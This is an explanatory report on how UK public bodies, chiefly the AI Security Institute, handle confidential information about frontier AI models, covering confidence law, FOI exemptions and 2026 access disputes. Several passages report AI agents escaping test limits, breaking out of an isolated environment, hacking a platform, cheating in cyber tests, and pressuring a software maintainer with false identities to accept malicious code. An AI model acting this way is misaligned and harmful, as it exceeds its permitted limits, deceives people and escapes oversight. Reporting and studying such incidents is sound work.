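# Confidentiality and disclosure rules for frontier AI model information held by UK public bodies

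## What public bodies learn about frontier models, and which rules govern it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and know a good deal about them that they do not publish. Some of this information reaches British public bodies, mainly the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI tests frontier models, often before public release (pre-deployment testing), and has no statutory powers of its own. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, receives reports of attacks that used AI. Ministers also hear from developers. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham pressed the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in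 their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

No single Act governs what these bodies may do with what they learn. Several layers of rules apply, and much depends on the kind of information, because leaking a release date harms different people from leaking a method for defeating a safeguard.

### Seven kinds of information

The most basic fact a public body may need to keep confidential is that a model exists. In October 2026 the AI minister confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models", a phrase in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that identifies neither the developer nor the model. An early leak harms the developer, because rivals learn its timetable and customers may put off buying its current product. It benefits those rivals and,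 to a degree, the public, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it, and outsiders can't ask about its safeguards unless they know it exists. Another government may also object to a leak, since one that wants to see a model first presumably does not want a British press notice to announce it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that news broke in September 2026 that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

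Architecture and training details, such as the mix of data used to train a model and the order in which it was used, are closer to a classic trade secret. A competitor or a laboratory in a rival state could copy them, so the loss from disclosure would fall on the developer and perhaps on its home country. Independent researchers would gain something, but most of the public would not. English courts already have a way of measuring such a loss. Farrer & Co's *Information Matters* describes a case in which a company called Bakkavor used the secret recipes of another, Kerry. To protect Kerry's head start, which would shrink over time, the court stopped Bakkavor from using the recipes for about nine months, roughly the time they had saved it.

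The effects of publishing a test result depend largely on whether it names a model or developer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably finish in AISI's tests had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Publishing that trend does little harm to any one developer. A named finding is a published result or conclusion that identifies the model or developer concerned, such as AISI's result that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Such a finding may lose the developer customers or, with some customers, work as an advertisement. It also warns people who defend networks and gives attackers a hint about which tool to get. Developers evidently care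 about the detail of what outsiders publish. In an exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Testers can also find wording that defeats a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse, say, to help with a weapon. Anyone who learns that wording could use it too. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-deployment evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If it published a working method before the developer had repaired the model, it would help people who want to misuse the model, and the public would bear most of the harm. Disclosing only that a safeguard failed is much less dangerous, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would want to know.

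Models also now find large numbers of vulnerabilities in other people's software. The Cabinet Office announced that two government pilots with frontier AI had helped to identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Such vulnerabilities put at risk the owner of the flawed program and everyone who runs it, including foreign governments. A hostile intelligence service would value a list of them before they are fixed. Once the owner has issued a fix, publication mostly helps defenders, though users who are slow to install it remain at risk.

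Incident reports tend to mix several of these kinds of information. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the episode in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked the minister what reporting requirements applied. A full report of such an incident would embarrass the developer, might expose it to legal claims, and could reveal a flaw that attackers can still exploit. Narayan told Parliament that in one of the summer's cases an agent broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. But Narayan also said that existing best practice would almost certainly have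 prevented the incidents, a lesson other developers can act on only if somebody tells them what went wrong.

Disclosing energy use is mostly harmless by comparison, but competitors can learn something from it. Suppose a developer tells a public body that one training run drew 100 megawatts for 90 days, or 216 gigawatt-hours. If this were disclosed, a competitor who assumes that each chip and its cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts could calculate that the run used about 70,000 chips, and then roughly estimate the computing power behind the model. Disclosure would harm the developer a little, and a state that keeps its computing capacity secret might object, but it would help grid planners and people who live beside a data centre.

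Most of this information becomes less sensitive over time, but at very different rates. A model's existence stops being secret when the model is released, while a safeguard flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, which may take a week or never happen. A single fixed period of secrecy will therefore be too long or too short for most of the information.

### Four layers of rules

The first layer is the access agreement, the contract or memorandum under which a developer lets a public body test its models. *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (Megarry, 1969), the High Court judgment that English lawyers still use on confidential information, starts from the wording of the contract where there is one. An agreement can settle which officials see the model, whether results may go to other departments, and whether the developer reads a report before it is published. It binds only the parties,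 so a journalist who obtains a leaked report has not breached it, and it cannot override duties that Parliament has placed on the public body. A developer that feels betrayed can withhold its next model, because AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and this is probably a stronger sanction than a lawsuit.

Behind the agreement lies the duty of confidence, the common-law duty not to disclose information received in confidence. It needs no contract. *Coco v Clark* concerned a two-stroke engine for a moped: Marco Coco had shown his designs to a company during negotiations, the talks broke down, and the company began making a moped of its own. Megarry held that a claimant who cannot rely on a contract must normally establish three elements:

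1. The information has "the necessary quality of confidence about it", which rules out anything already public.
2. The claimant imparted it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient used it without authority, to the claimant's detriment. (Megarry left open whether detriment is always necessary.)

The court refused Coco an injunction because he could not show that the information was confidential or that the company had used it, although the circumstances in which he shared it were confidential enough. The Competition Law Association (2015) treats the three requirements as the generally accepted modern statement of the law, and Farrer & Co note that the House of Lords and the Supreme Court have endorsed the case.

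A safeguard flaw that an AISI tester finds in an unreleased model seems to meet all three elements of breach of confidence: the flaw is not public, the developer supplied the model in confidence, and publication would harm the developer. But the developer did not tell AISI about the flaw, because AISI's own staff discovered it. The developer would reply that they could discover it only through access given in confidence. That is probably a good argument, but a careful access agreement would settle the question in advance.

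The government can also claim confidence, but it must show that disclosure would harm the public interest, which a developer suing over its trade secrets need not do. *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990) concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former MI5 officer. With one judge dissenting, the House of Lords held that the *Observer* and the *Guardian* had not breached their duty of confidence with articles of June 1986, because nothing in them damaged the public interest. The *Sunday Times*, which had begun to serialise the book itself, was in breach. So if ministers wanted to stop a newspaper from printing AISI's own assessment of a model, they would have to show that publication would harm the public, not just that it would be embarrassing.

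The duty is subject to a public interest defence, and the nearest precedent for disclosing a safety test is *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985). Lion Laboratories made the Intoximeter, a breath-testing machine whose readings courts used to convict drivers. Internal documents about how well it worked reached a newspaper. The Court of Appeal accepted that the documents were confidential, that someone had taken them unlawfully, and that nobody had proved a single wrongful conviction. It still refused to stop publication, and it did not require serious wrongdoing by the company before the defence could apply. The same reasoning could easily apply to a suppressed test of a model on which police or doctors rely. But the defence is a poor basis for a publication policy, because it obliges nobody to publish. It helps people who have already disclosed something, or are about to, and have ended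 up in court, where the result depends on how one judge weighs the public interest.

Parliament can replace this weighing with a statutory bar, a provision in an Act that forbids a public body to disclose certain information, often under threat of prosecution. Civil servants at AISI are already subject to one under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it an offence for Crown servants to make damaging disclosures of certain information, including confidential information obtained from another state. That could cover an American agency's review of a model. Regulators are often subject to much wider bars, which cover most of the information companies give them.

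Parliament adds information gateways because a bar on disclosure without exceptions would make the information useless. These provisions permit disclosure to a named recipient or for a named purpose despite a duty of confidence or statutory bar. They are consistent with the older law, since the Law Commission's paper on breach of confidence lists disclosure "required or authorized by statute" among the defences. Most gateways permit disclosure but do not compel it, and the permission may not cover onward disclosure, in which a body passes on information it received through a gateway. For example, an AI regulator might learn from a developer of a flaw in hospital software and use a gateway to tell the NCSC. If the NCSC then wants to warn the hospitals, it has to wait for consent unless the legislation also permits that further disclosure.

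The last of these rules is the public's right to request information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone may ask a public authority for recorded information it holds, and the authority must supply it unless an exemption applies. A qualified exemption applies only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it, while an absolute exemption requires no such weighing under the Act. If another Act prohibits disclosure, an absolute exemption applies. Legislators who draft a broad prohibition for an AI regulator therefore also limit what the public can obtain through requests, perhaps without giving this much thought.

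### A team in government and a body under an Act

AISI's staff act for ministers, who can do many ordinary things without an Act of Parliament, such as signing a memorandum with a company or publishing a report, but need Parliament's authority to force anyone to do anything. A body created by statute has only the powers its Act gives it and whatever is reasonably incidental to them, and the courts can enforce those limits strictly. In 1991 the House of Lords held that a London council's interest-rate swaps were void because no Act empowered the council to make them, so the banks that had agreed the swaps could not enforce them.

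Turning AISI into a statutory regulator would therefore mean legislating for things it can now do without a specific statutory power. The Act would have to give it power to demand, share and publish information. A drafter could leave the powers to share and publish implied, but that is risky where a company has handed over information under compulsion, because courts confine the use of such material to the purposes for which Parliament granted the power. A developer could challenge any publication that the Act did not plainly cover. An express power to publish would give the regulator an answer to that challenge and to a claim for breach of confidence. AISI currently has more freedom on paper, but developers voluntarily provided nearly everything it holds about unreleased models, on terms they accepted.

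### The law at the end of 2026

No frontier AI Act exists. The UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which it published on 18 November. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs under Byrne's chairmanship, identified ten gaps. Half of them are about who gets to know what:

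- no statutory powers for model access
- no independent verification of safety claims
- no safety evidence before release
- no mandatory incident reporting
- insufficient protection for whistleblowers

The remaining five gaps concern conduct and its consequences. The committee found no definitions of acceptable harm, insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment, no power to restrict or halt deployment, insufficient safeguards for irreversible release (a model cannot be recalled once its weights are public), and inadequate liability and redress. It wrote that AISI is "not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. Filling the information gaps would give officials far more sensitive material than AISI receives now, much of it by compulsion, so Parliament would have to settle the bar on disclosure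 and the gateways that permit it at the same time. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had found the existing law "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate regulation.

Ministers have taken varying positions on AI legislation. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That same month the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. On 30 November Burnham proposed four international guardrails, one of which is that developers be open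 with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common standards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new frontier AI law and any legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that if Britain legislated, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that officials similarly fear AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. The fear has some basis, but September's interruption is weak evidence for it, because the White House requested that interruption when Britain had no frontier AI law and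 AISI depended entirely on goodwill. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

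## The AI Security Institute: confidentiality by agreement

AISI has no statute of its own, so its staff rely on agreements with the companies, the ordinary duty of confidence and ministers' judgement. Outsiders mostly have to infer how this works from what AISI publishes.

### A new home in the Cabinet Office

AISI used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answered for it in Parliament. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other government departments. By September the Cabinet Office was answering journalists' questions about AISI's access to models. It also announced Jade Leung's appointment as AISI's Vice-Chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung became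 security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce at the same time.

The move probably changes little in law, because AISI is still part of a government department and its promises to developers are still the government's promises. But it does bring sensitive findings closer to the Prime Minister and to officials who have other jobs. An official with two posts who learns in one that an unreleased model can do something dangerous is unlikely to forget it in the other. A developer might reasonably ask whether its agreement with AISI also covers the Taskforce. That depends on whether the agreement names AISI, the department or the whole government as the recipient. A developer that signed while AISI was in the science department might also ask what information the officials there may keep.

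### What is public about the agreements

Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models before and after release, as Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By October 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models on that basis.

In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Its specialists look for ways around the companies' safeguards so that the companies can fix them, and CAISI, the American government's testing body, does similar work alongside AISI. Both companies gave AISI "non-public tooling and safeguard details". These details are among the most sensitive information of this kind, because someone who knows how a filter works can defeat it more easily. AISI can also switch off the developers' filters against cyber misuse during its tests, which gives it access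 to versions of the models that customers cannot buy.

That description contains no terms on confidentiality, review before publication or intellectual property. The government published general memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding and deal largely with economic growth and public services. AISI announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 on testing dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and making society more resilient. AISI's one-line summaries of these two partnerships do not mention secrecy, and the Google DeepMind summary does not say what the research covers. The detailed terms for handing over an unreleased model would normally be in a testing contract or a non-disclosure agreement, and AISI does not quote from one in any of these descriptions.

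Where an agreement has no confidentiality terms, the duty of confidence provides much of the same protection. It is less reliable for flaws that AISI's staff discovered themselves, and how it applies to onward disclosure is unclear. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Whether AISI could share a finding about an unreleased Anthropic model with that counterpart would depend mainly on what Anthropic had agreed to.

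Review before publication could take several forms. A company might have ten days to point out factual errors and accidentally included secrets, which would only delay AISI. Or it might have a veto, which would let it decide what the public hears. AISI does not specify which arrangement applies, if either does, in its description of the work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its publications are better evidence. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted this published, so it probably does not have a veto that it uses freely. But this is weak evidence about milder forms of influence, because outsiders cannot compare the published findings with any that AISI softened, delayed or dropped.

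AISI evidently keeps the intellectual property rights to much of what its staff write, because it publishes a good deal of it. It released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024, and parts of the engineering behind its evaluations in June 2026. The rights are less clear when a test works only because a developer explained its safeguards in private, and a contract should say who may reuse such a test. Nobody owns the finding that a model failed a test, since copyright protects the wording of a report and not the facts in it, so a developer that wants to keep the finding private needs a promise of confidentiality.

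### The "running commentary" answer

The clearest official statement of policy came on 14 January 2026. A parliamentarian had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" or on which models it has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The minister added that AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

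The minister's refusal covered even models that were already public. An answer would have shown which companies cooperate with AISI without leaking a release date. The refusal protected companies that had given AISI a great deal and any that had given it nothing, and the public could not tell them apart.

Refusing to comment every time is defensible, because if ministers confirmed access to four companies' models and declined to comment on a fifth, people would guess what the silence meant. But this only works if the government sticks to it, and it has not. When journalists asked in September about a model that AISI had not received, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had also revealed in November 2025 that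 it had examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The government seems to disclose access when it suits the government and, presumably, when the developer doesn't mind.

AISI describes its policy more loosely. On its website, it says it shares "many of our tools, findings, and organisational updates", which commits it to very little. The list of publications is more informative. AISI has published assessments of named models from OpenAI and Anthropic and, in July 2026, a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It also publishes findings about models in general, such as that it had seen cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

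AISI also publishes some weaknesses in safeguards. In February 2026 it described an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. Knowing that such attacks can be automated is useful to anyone relying on those defences, but it may also encourage people who want to build such an attack.

Publication has sometimes given outsiders information they could get nowhere else. In April AISI assessed an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. PoliticsHome described this as the world's only independent assessment of Mythos, and said the British government was the only one besides the American government known to have direct access. If AISI had not published the result, companies without access to the model would have had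 to rely on Anthropic's own claims about what it could do.

AISI does not always control what becomes public, because ministers can publish its advice. AISI sent its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and Downing Street published it on the government's website the next day. A developer that wants its secrets kept out of such a letter has to either trust AISI's drafting and Downing Street's judgement or have a contract that binds both.

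### Named findings about two OpenAI models

AISI's report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, shows how much it can publish about a named product. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers let a model practise attacks. AISI had hardened this one and had not planted a way in. It disclosed the following:

- Both models took over the network without human help in every run that AISI completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.
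- The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.
- AISI had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended.
- Both models did original security research during the attacks.
- The result, in AISI's view, supports the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models for cyber risk.

A competitor could not work out from these findings how OpenAI designed or trained the models. An attacker would learn which product to seek and roughly what an attack might cost, but not which flaws the models exploited. The findings also omit much that the public might want to know, including any success rate against a company whose staff are monitoring the network, when AISI first received each model and on what terms, and whether OpenAI read a draft.

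AISI deserves credit for mentioning its own setup error, which makes the result less impressive. But the report was fairly easy to publish. Both models were already public, and AISI agreed with OpenAI's rating of them. The September finding about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations is better evidence of independence, because AISI published it only weeks after OpenAI gave it pre-release access to the model.

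### When AISI was at fault

In the summer of 2026 AISI had to decide what to disclose about a failure of its own. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in one of its cyber tests went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

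AISI made its first statement a week later, on Tuesday 4 August, a date inferred from MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and it published a technical report alongside the statement.

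AISI was also fairly frank about its own part in the incident. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' filters off, and it admitted that it had not revisited that risk quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring in place while the test ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI still called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and presented the discovery as the kind it exists to make. That is partly fair, since its own staff caught the problem. But AISI set up the test, made mistakes in it and then wrote the public account, so it had an obvious interest in how that account read. It said that it intended to have METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, review the incident, and that the two were still settling the scope.

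The statement does not name the software project or its maintainer, and it identifies only the two models that misbehaved out of the seven tested. Withholding the names of the project and maintainer protects people who had done nothing wrong. The reason for not naming the other five models is less clear. Their developers might have welcomed being named, and a buyer comparing products would have liked to know which models had not misbehaved.

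Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, where most of this had happened, and worked with it to notify users the agent had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. AISI chose this order of events and the one-week delay. No statute required either, and AISI could lawfully have taken longer.

The fuller account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, followed on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. AISI had replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Telling the model that its target was a real, unconnected person did not make it attack less often, though newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic published its own assessment that month, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Whatever the access agreement contained, it did not stop either side from discussing an embarrassing failure of a named model in some detail.

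### How AISI lost access in September 2026 and reportedly regained it in October

On 1 September, four weeks after AISI's first statement about the incident, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners without giving AISI access beforehand. The *Financial Times* first reported this, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claims that comparable American organisations did get access and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute had no access before the release.

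The timing could suggest that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its candour, but another explanation that soon appeared fits somewhat better. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not explained the decision or linked it to the July findings. AISI had named OpenAI in the same statement, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. This comparison is inconclusive, however, because OpenAI came out of the incident much better than Anthropic did.

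On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber policy. An unnamed senior official told *Politico* that the aim was to make American systems secure before the models went to partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies". A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes both reports. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply to *Politico* or Bloomberg.

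The closest thing to an on-record statement is in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1, which said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to others in the US and abroad. This is consistent with a government request, but the announcement does not mention one.

Accounts differ on how firm the request was and which models it covered. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. Most other coverage says it asked them to, which would have left them free to decline. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with three models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once a model is on general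 sale, AISI can presumably buy the same access as any other customer. But it loses access before release, when the developer can still fix a flaw before it reaches customers, and perhaps also access to the version without filters and the private details of the safeguards.

The reversal is less well documented than the request. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped its objection, and according to Butcher's summary of that report, Narayan had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. Reuters relayed the report, but representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The following day the Cabinet Office said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but it did not name them, so its statement only partly confirms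 the reversal.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the interval between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports rather than a measured period without access. Nobody has published the date of the White House's request or the date a developer next handed over a model. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released 40 days before the report of the reversal.

The American official's stated concern was about who should see a powerful model first, and had little to do with commercial secrecy. Nobody accused AISI of leaking, and Anthropic had not complained in public that British officials were careless with its trade secrets. The concern did involve a kind of confidentiality, because a model that can find flaws in American systems is more dangerous in other hands until those flaws are fixed. But AISI could not have resolved it by promising Anthropic stricter secrecy, because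 Anthropic was not the one objecting. The two countries' April 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share access to them did not resolve it either.

In June, Washington had gone further than asking and imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Anthropic's Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 affair that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory, since an institute that depends on volunteers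 "has no teeth".

McBride may be too pessimistic, given that access apparently returned within weeks. Newton-Rex's remedy would help against a White House request, because a legal duty in Britain would give the company a good reason to refuse. It would help much less against an export restriction, because the company would then have to break either British or American law.

The American rules are also partly secret. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the US administration had declined to publish its framework for AI security, and that organisations from both left and right had written to ask for it. If that framework governs which allies see a model and when, AISI's access depends partly on a document that the British public cannot read and could not obtain from Washington through a British court or information request.

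## A Freedom of Information request for model test results

Nobody in Britain can make Washington publish its framework, but anyone can ask the British government for information that it holds itself. Suppose a journalist has read AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on GPT-6 Astra and wants to see what lies behind it. On Monday 7 December the journalist emails the Cabinet Office and asks for:

- (a) the agreement under which OpenAI let AISI test the model before release
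- (b) AISI's full evaluation report on the model
- (c) the amount of energy the tests used

Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, the journalist need not give a reason for the request. They would probably get part of (a), little of (b) beyond what AISI has already published, and perhaps all of (c), if AISI has the figure.

### From the Cabinet Office to a ministerial veto

A request must be in writing, give a name and an address for correspondence, and describe the information. The science department, which used to answer requests about AISI, no longer exists. According to the government's page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, its work went to two other departments and the Cabinet Office in 2026. Some of AISI's older papers may therefore be held outside the Cabinet Office, but the Cabinet Office has a duty to give reasonable advice and assistance, so it should help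 the journalist find them.

The Cabinet Office must reply promptly, and within twenty working days. For this request the deadline is 8 January 2027, because the Act excludes bank holidays in any part of the United Kingdom, including Scotland's on 4 January. If officials need longer to weigh the public interest, they can take whatever time is reasonable, but by the deadline they must name the exemption and estimate when they will decide.

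They can also refuse on cost grounds. The limit for a department is £600, or 24 hours of work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology relied on it to refuse a request for data from an exported ChatGPT history, which staff would first have had to convert into readable form. A request for the logs of every test run would probably exceed the limit too, so the journalist is wise to ask for a report.

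After a refusal, the requester usually asks for an internal review, in which the department reconsiders its decision. The Act does not oblige departments to offer one, but the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator of information rights, can turn away a complainant who has skipped it. The Commissioner can require the department to supply information about the case and then issues a decision notice. If the department ignores an order in that notice, the High Court can treat this as contempt of court. Either side can appeal against the notice to the First-tier Tribunal, which can review both the facts and the law. Further appeals, to the Upper Tribunal and then the courts, are limited to points of law.

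Only the complainant and the public authority can appeal to the tribunal against a decision notice, so a developer such as OpenAI depends on officials to defend its secrets, although it can ask to join the case. The minister for the Cabinet Office issues a code of practice that must cover consultation with people whose interests disclosure would affect, and the disclosure terms in public bodies' contracts. The department that houses AISI is therefore also responsible for the official guidance on what AISI should promise about disclosure in its contracts. A careful developer would still write a right to be consulted into its agreement.

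Ministers can also override a decision that goes against a department. Within twenty working days of the decision notice, or of the end of any appeal, a Cabinet minister or the Attorney General can certify that they have reasonable grounds for believing the department complied with the Act. The notice then ceases to have effect, and the minister must lay the certificate before Parliament. The courts can overturn a veto. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Attorney General had acted unlawfully in vetoing the release of Prince Charles's letters to ministers, which a tribunal had ordered. The veto covers only government departments, the Welsh government and bodies that the minister for the Cabinet Office designates. If Parliament turned AISI into an independent regulator, ministers would lose their veto over its papers unless they designated it.

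### How a department shows prejudice

If the public interests for and against disclosure are equal, a qualified exemption fails and the department must disclose. Several of these exemptions also apply only if disclosure "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" some interest. The First-tier Tribunal follows *Hogan*, a case involving Oxford City Council, in interpreting this phrase. The department first has to identify the interest at stake and how disclosure would damage it. It must then show that the damage would be real, actual or of substance, and that disclosure would cause it. Finally, it has to show how likely the damage is. "Would" means more likely than not, while "would be likely to" means a real and significant risk, even if the probability is below 50%. A department that says only that publishing GPT-6 Astra's scores would harm OpenAI has not met the first requirement, because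 it has not explained how. If it says that banks choosing between two models would probably drop OpenAI's after seeing a particular score, a tribunal can at least test that claim.

Vague claims of harm can fail, as a case about HMRC, the tax authority, shows. Thomas Elsbury asked on 14 December 2023 about HMRC's use of generative AI. HMRC refused to confirm or deny that it held the information, and the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in November 2024. The First-tier Tribunal overturned that decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, the tribunal gave considerable force to Elsbury's arguments about accountability and taxpayers' trust, and found that they outweighed the "speculative prejudice" that HMRC had put forward. But about a year and a half after his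 request, Elsbury won only an order that HMRC say whether it held the information and, if so, either supply it or give proper grounds for refusing.

The right to be told whether a public body holds information also matters for requests about AI models. Narayan told Parliament that the government does not give a running commentary on which models AISI is testing, but a ministerial policy is not an exemption. If someone asks whether AISI has a particular unreleased model, officials can refuse to say only under a provision that covers harm from the answer itself. They could hardly rely on one for GPT-6 Astra, because the Cabinet Office has already told journalists about that test.

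### The exemptions that matter

| Section | Subject | Type | What the department must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research | Qualified | The information comes from a research programme that is still running and is due to lead to a published report, and early disclosure would or would be likely to prejudice the programme, its participants or the authorities involved |
| 23 | Security bodies | Absolute | A listed body, such as MI5 or GCHQ, supplied the information directly or indirectly, or the information relates to one |
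| 24 | National security | Qualified | Safeguarding national security requires the exemption |
| 27 | International relations | Qualified | Disclosure would or would be likely to prejudice relations with another state or British interests abroad, or the information is confidential and came from another state |
| 31 | Law enforcement and regulatory functions | Qualified | Disclosure would or would be likely to prejudice, for example, the prevention of crime or an authority's work in finding out whether someone has broken the law |
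| 36 | Conduct of public affairs | Qualified | A minister reasonably believes that disclosure would or would be likely to inhibit frank advice or discussion, or otherwise prejudice the conduct of public affairs |
| 41 | Confidence | Absolute | The authority obtained the information from someone else, and somebody could successfully sue over its publication |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Qualified | The information is a trade secret, or disclosure would or would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests |
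| 44 | Bars in other laws | Absolute | Another Act, an obligation carried over from EU law or the law of contempt forbids disclosure |

Section 22A suits AISI well, because AISI publishes research and often tests one model as part of a longer programme. The exemption can cover raw data that will never appear in the published report. But it ends with the programme, and it would not apply if AISI tested a model with no intention of reporting on it. Section 22 covers information that an authority already intends to publish, provided that waiting is reasonable. The Department for Work and Pensions relied on it to withhold a list of the AI tools it planned to add to a public register. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) rejected this and gave the department 30 days to hand over whatever part of the list it had not already published.

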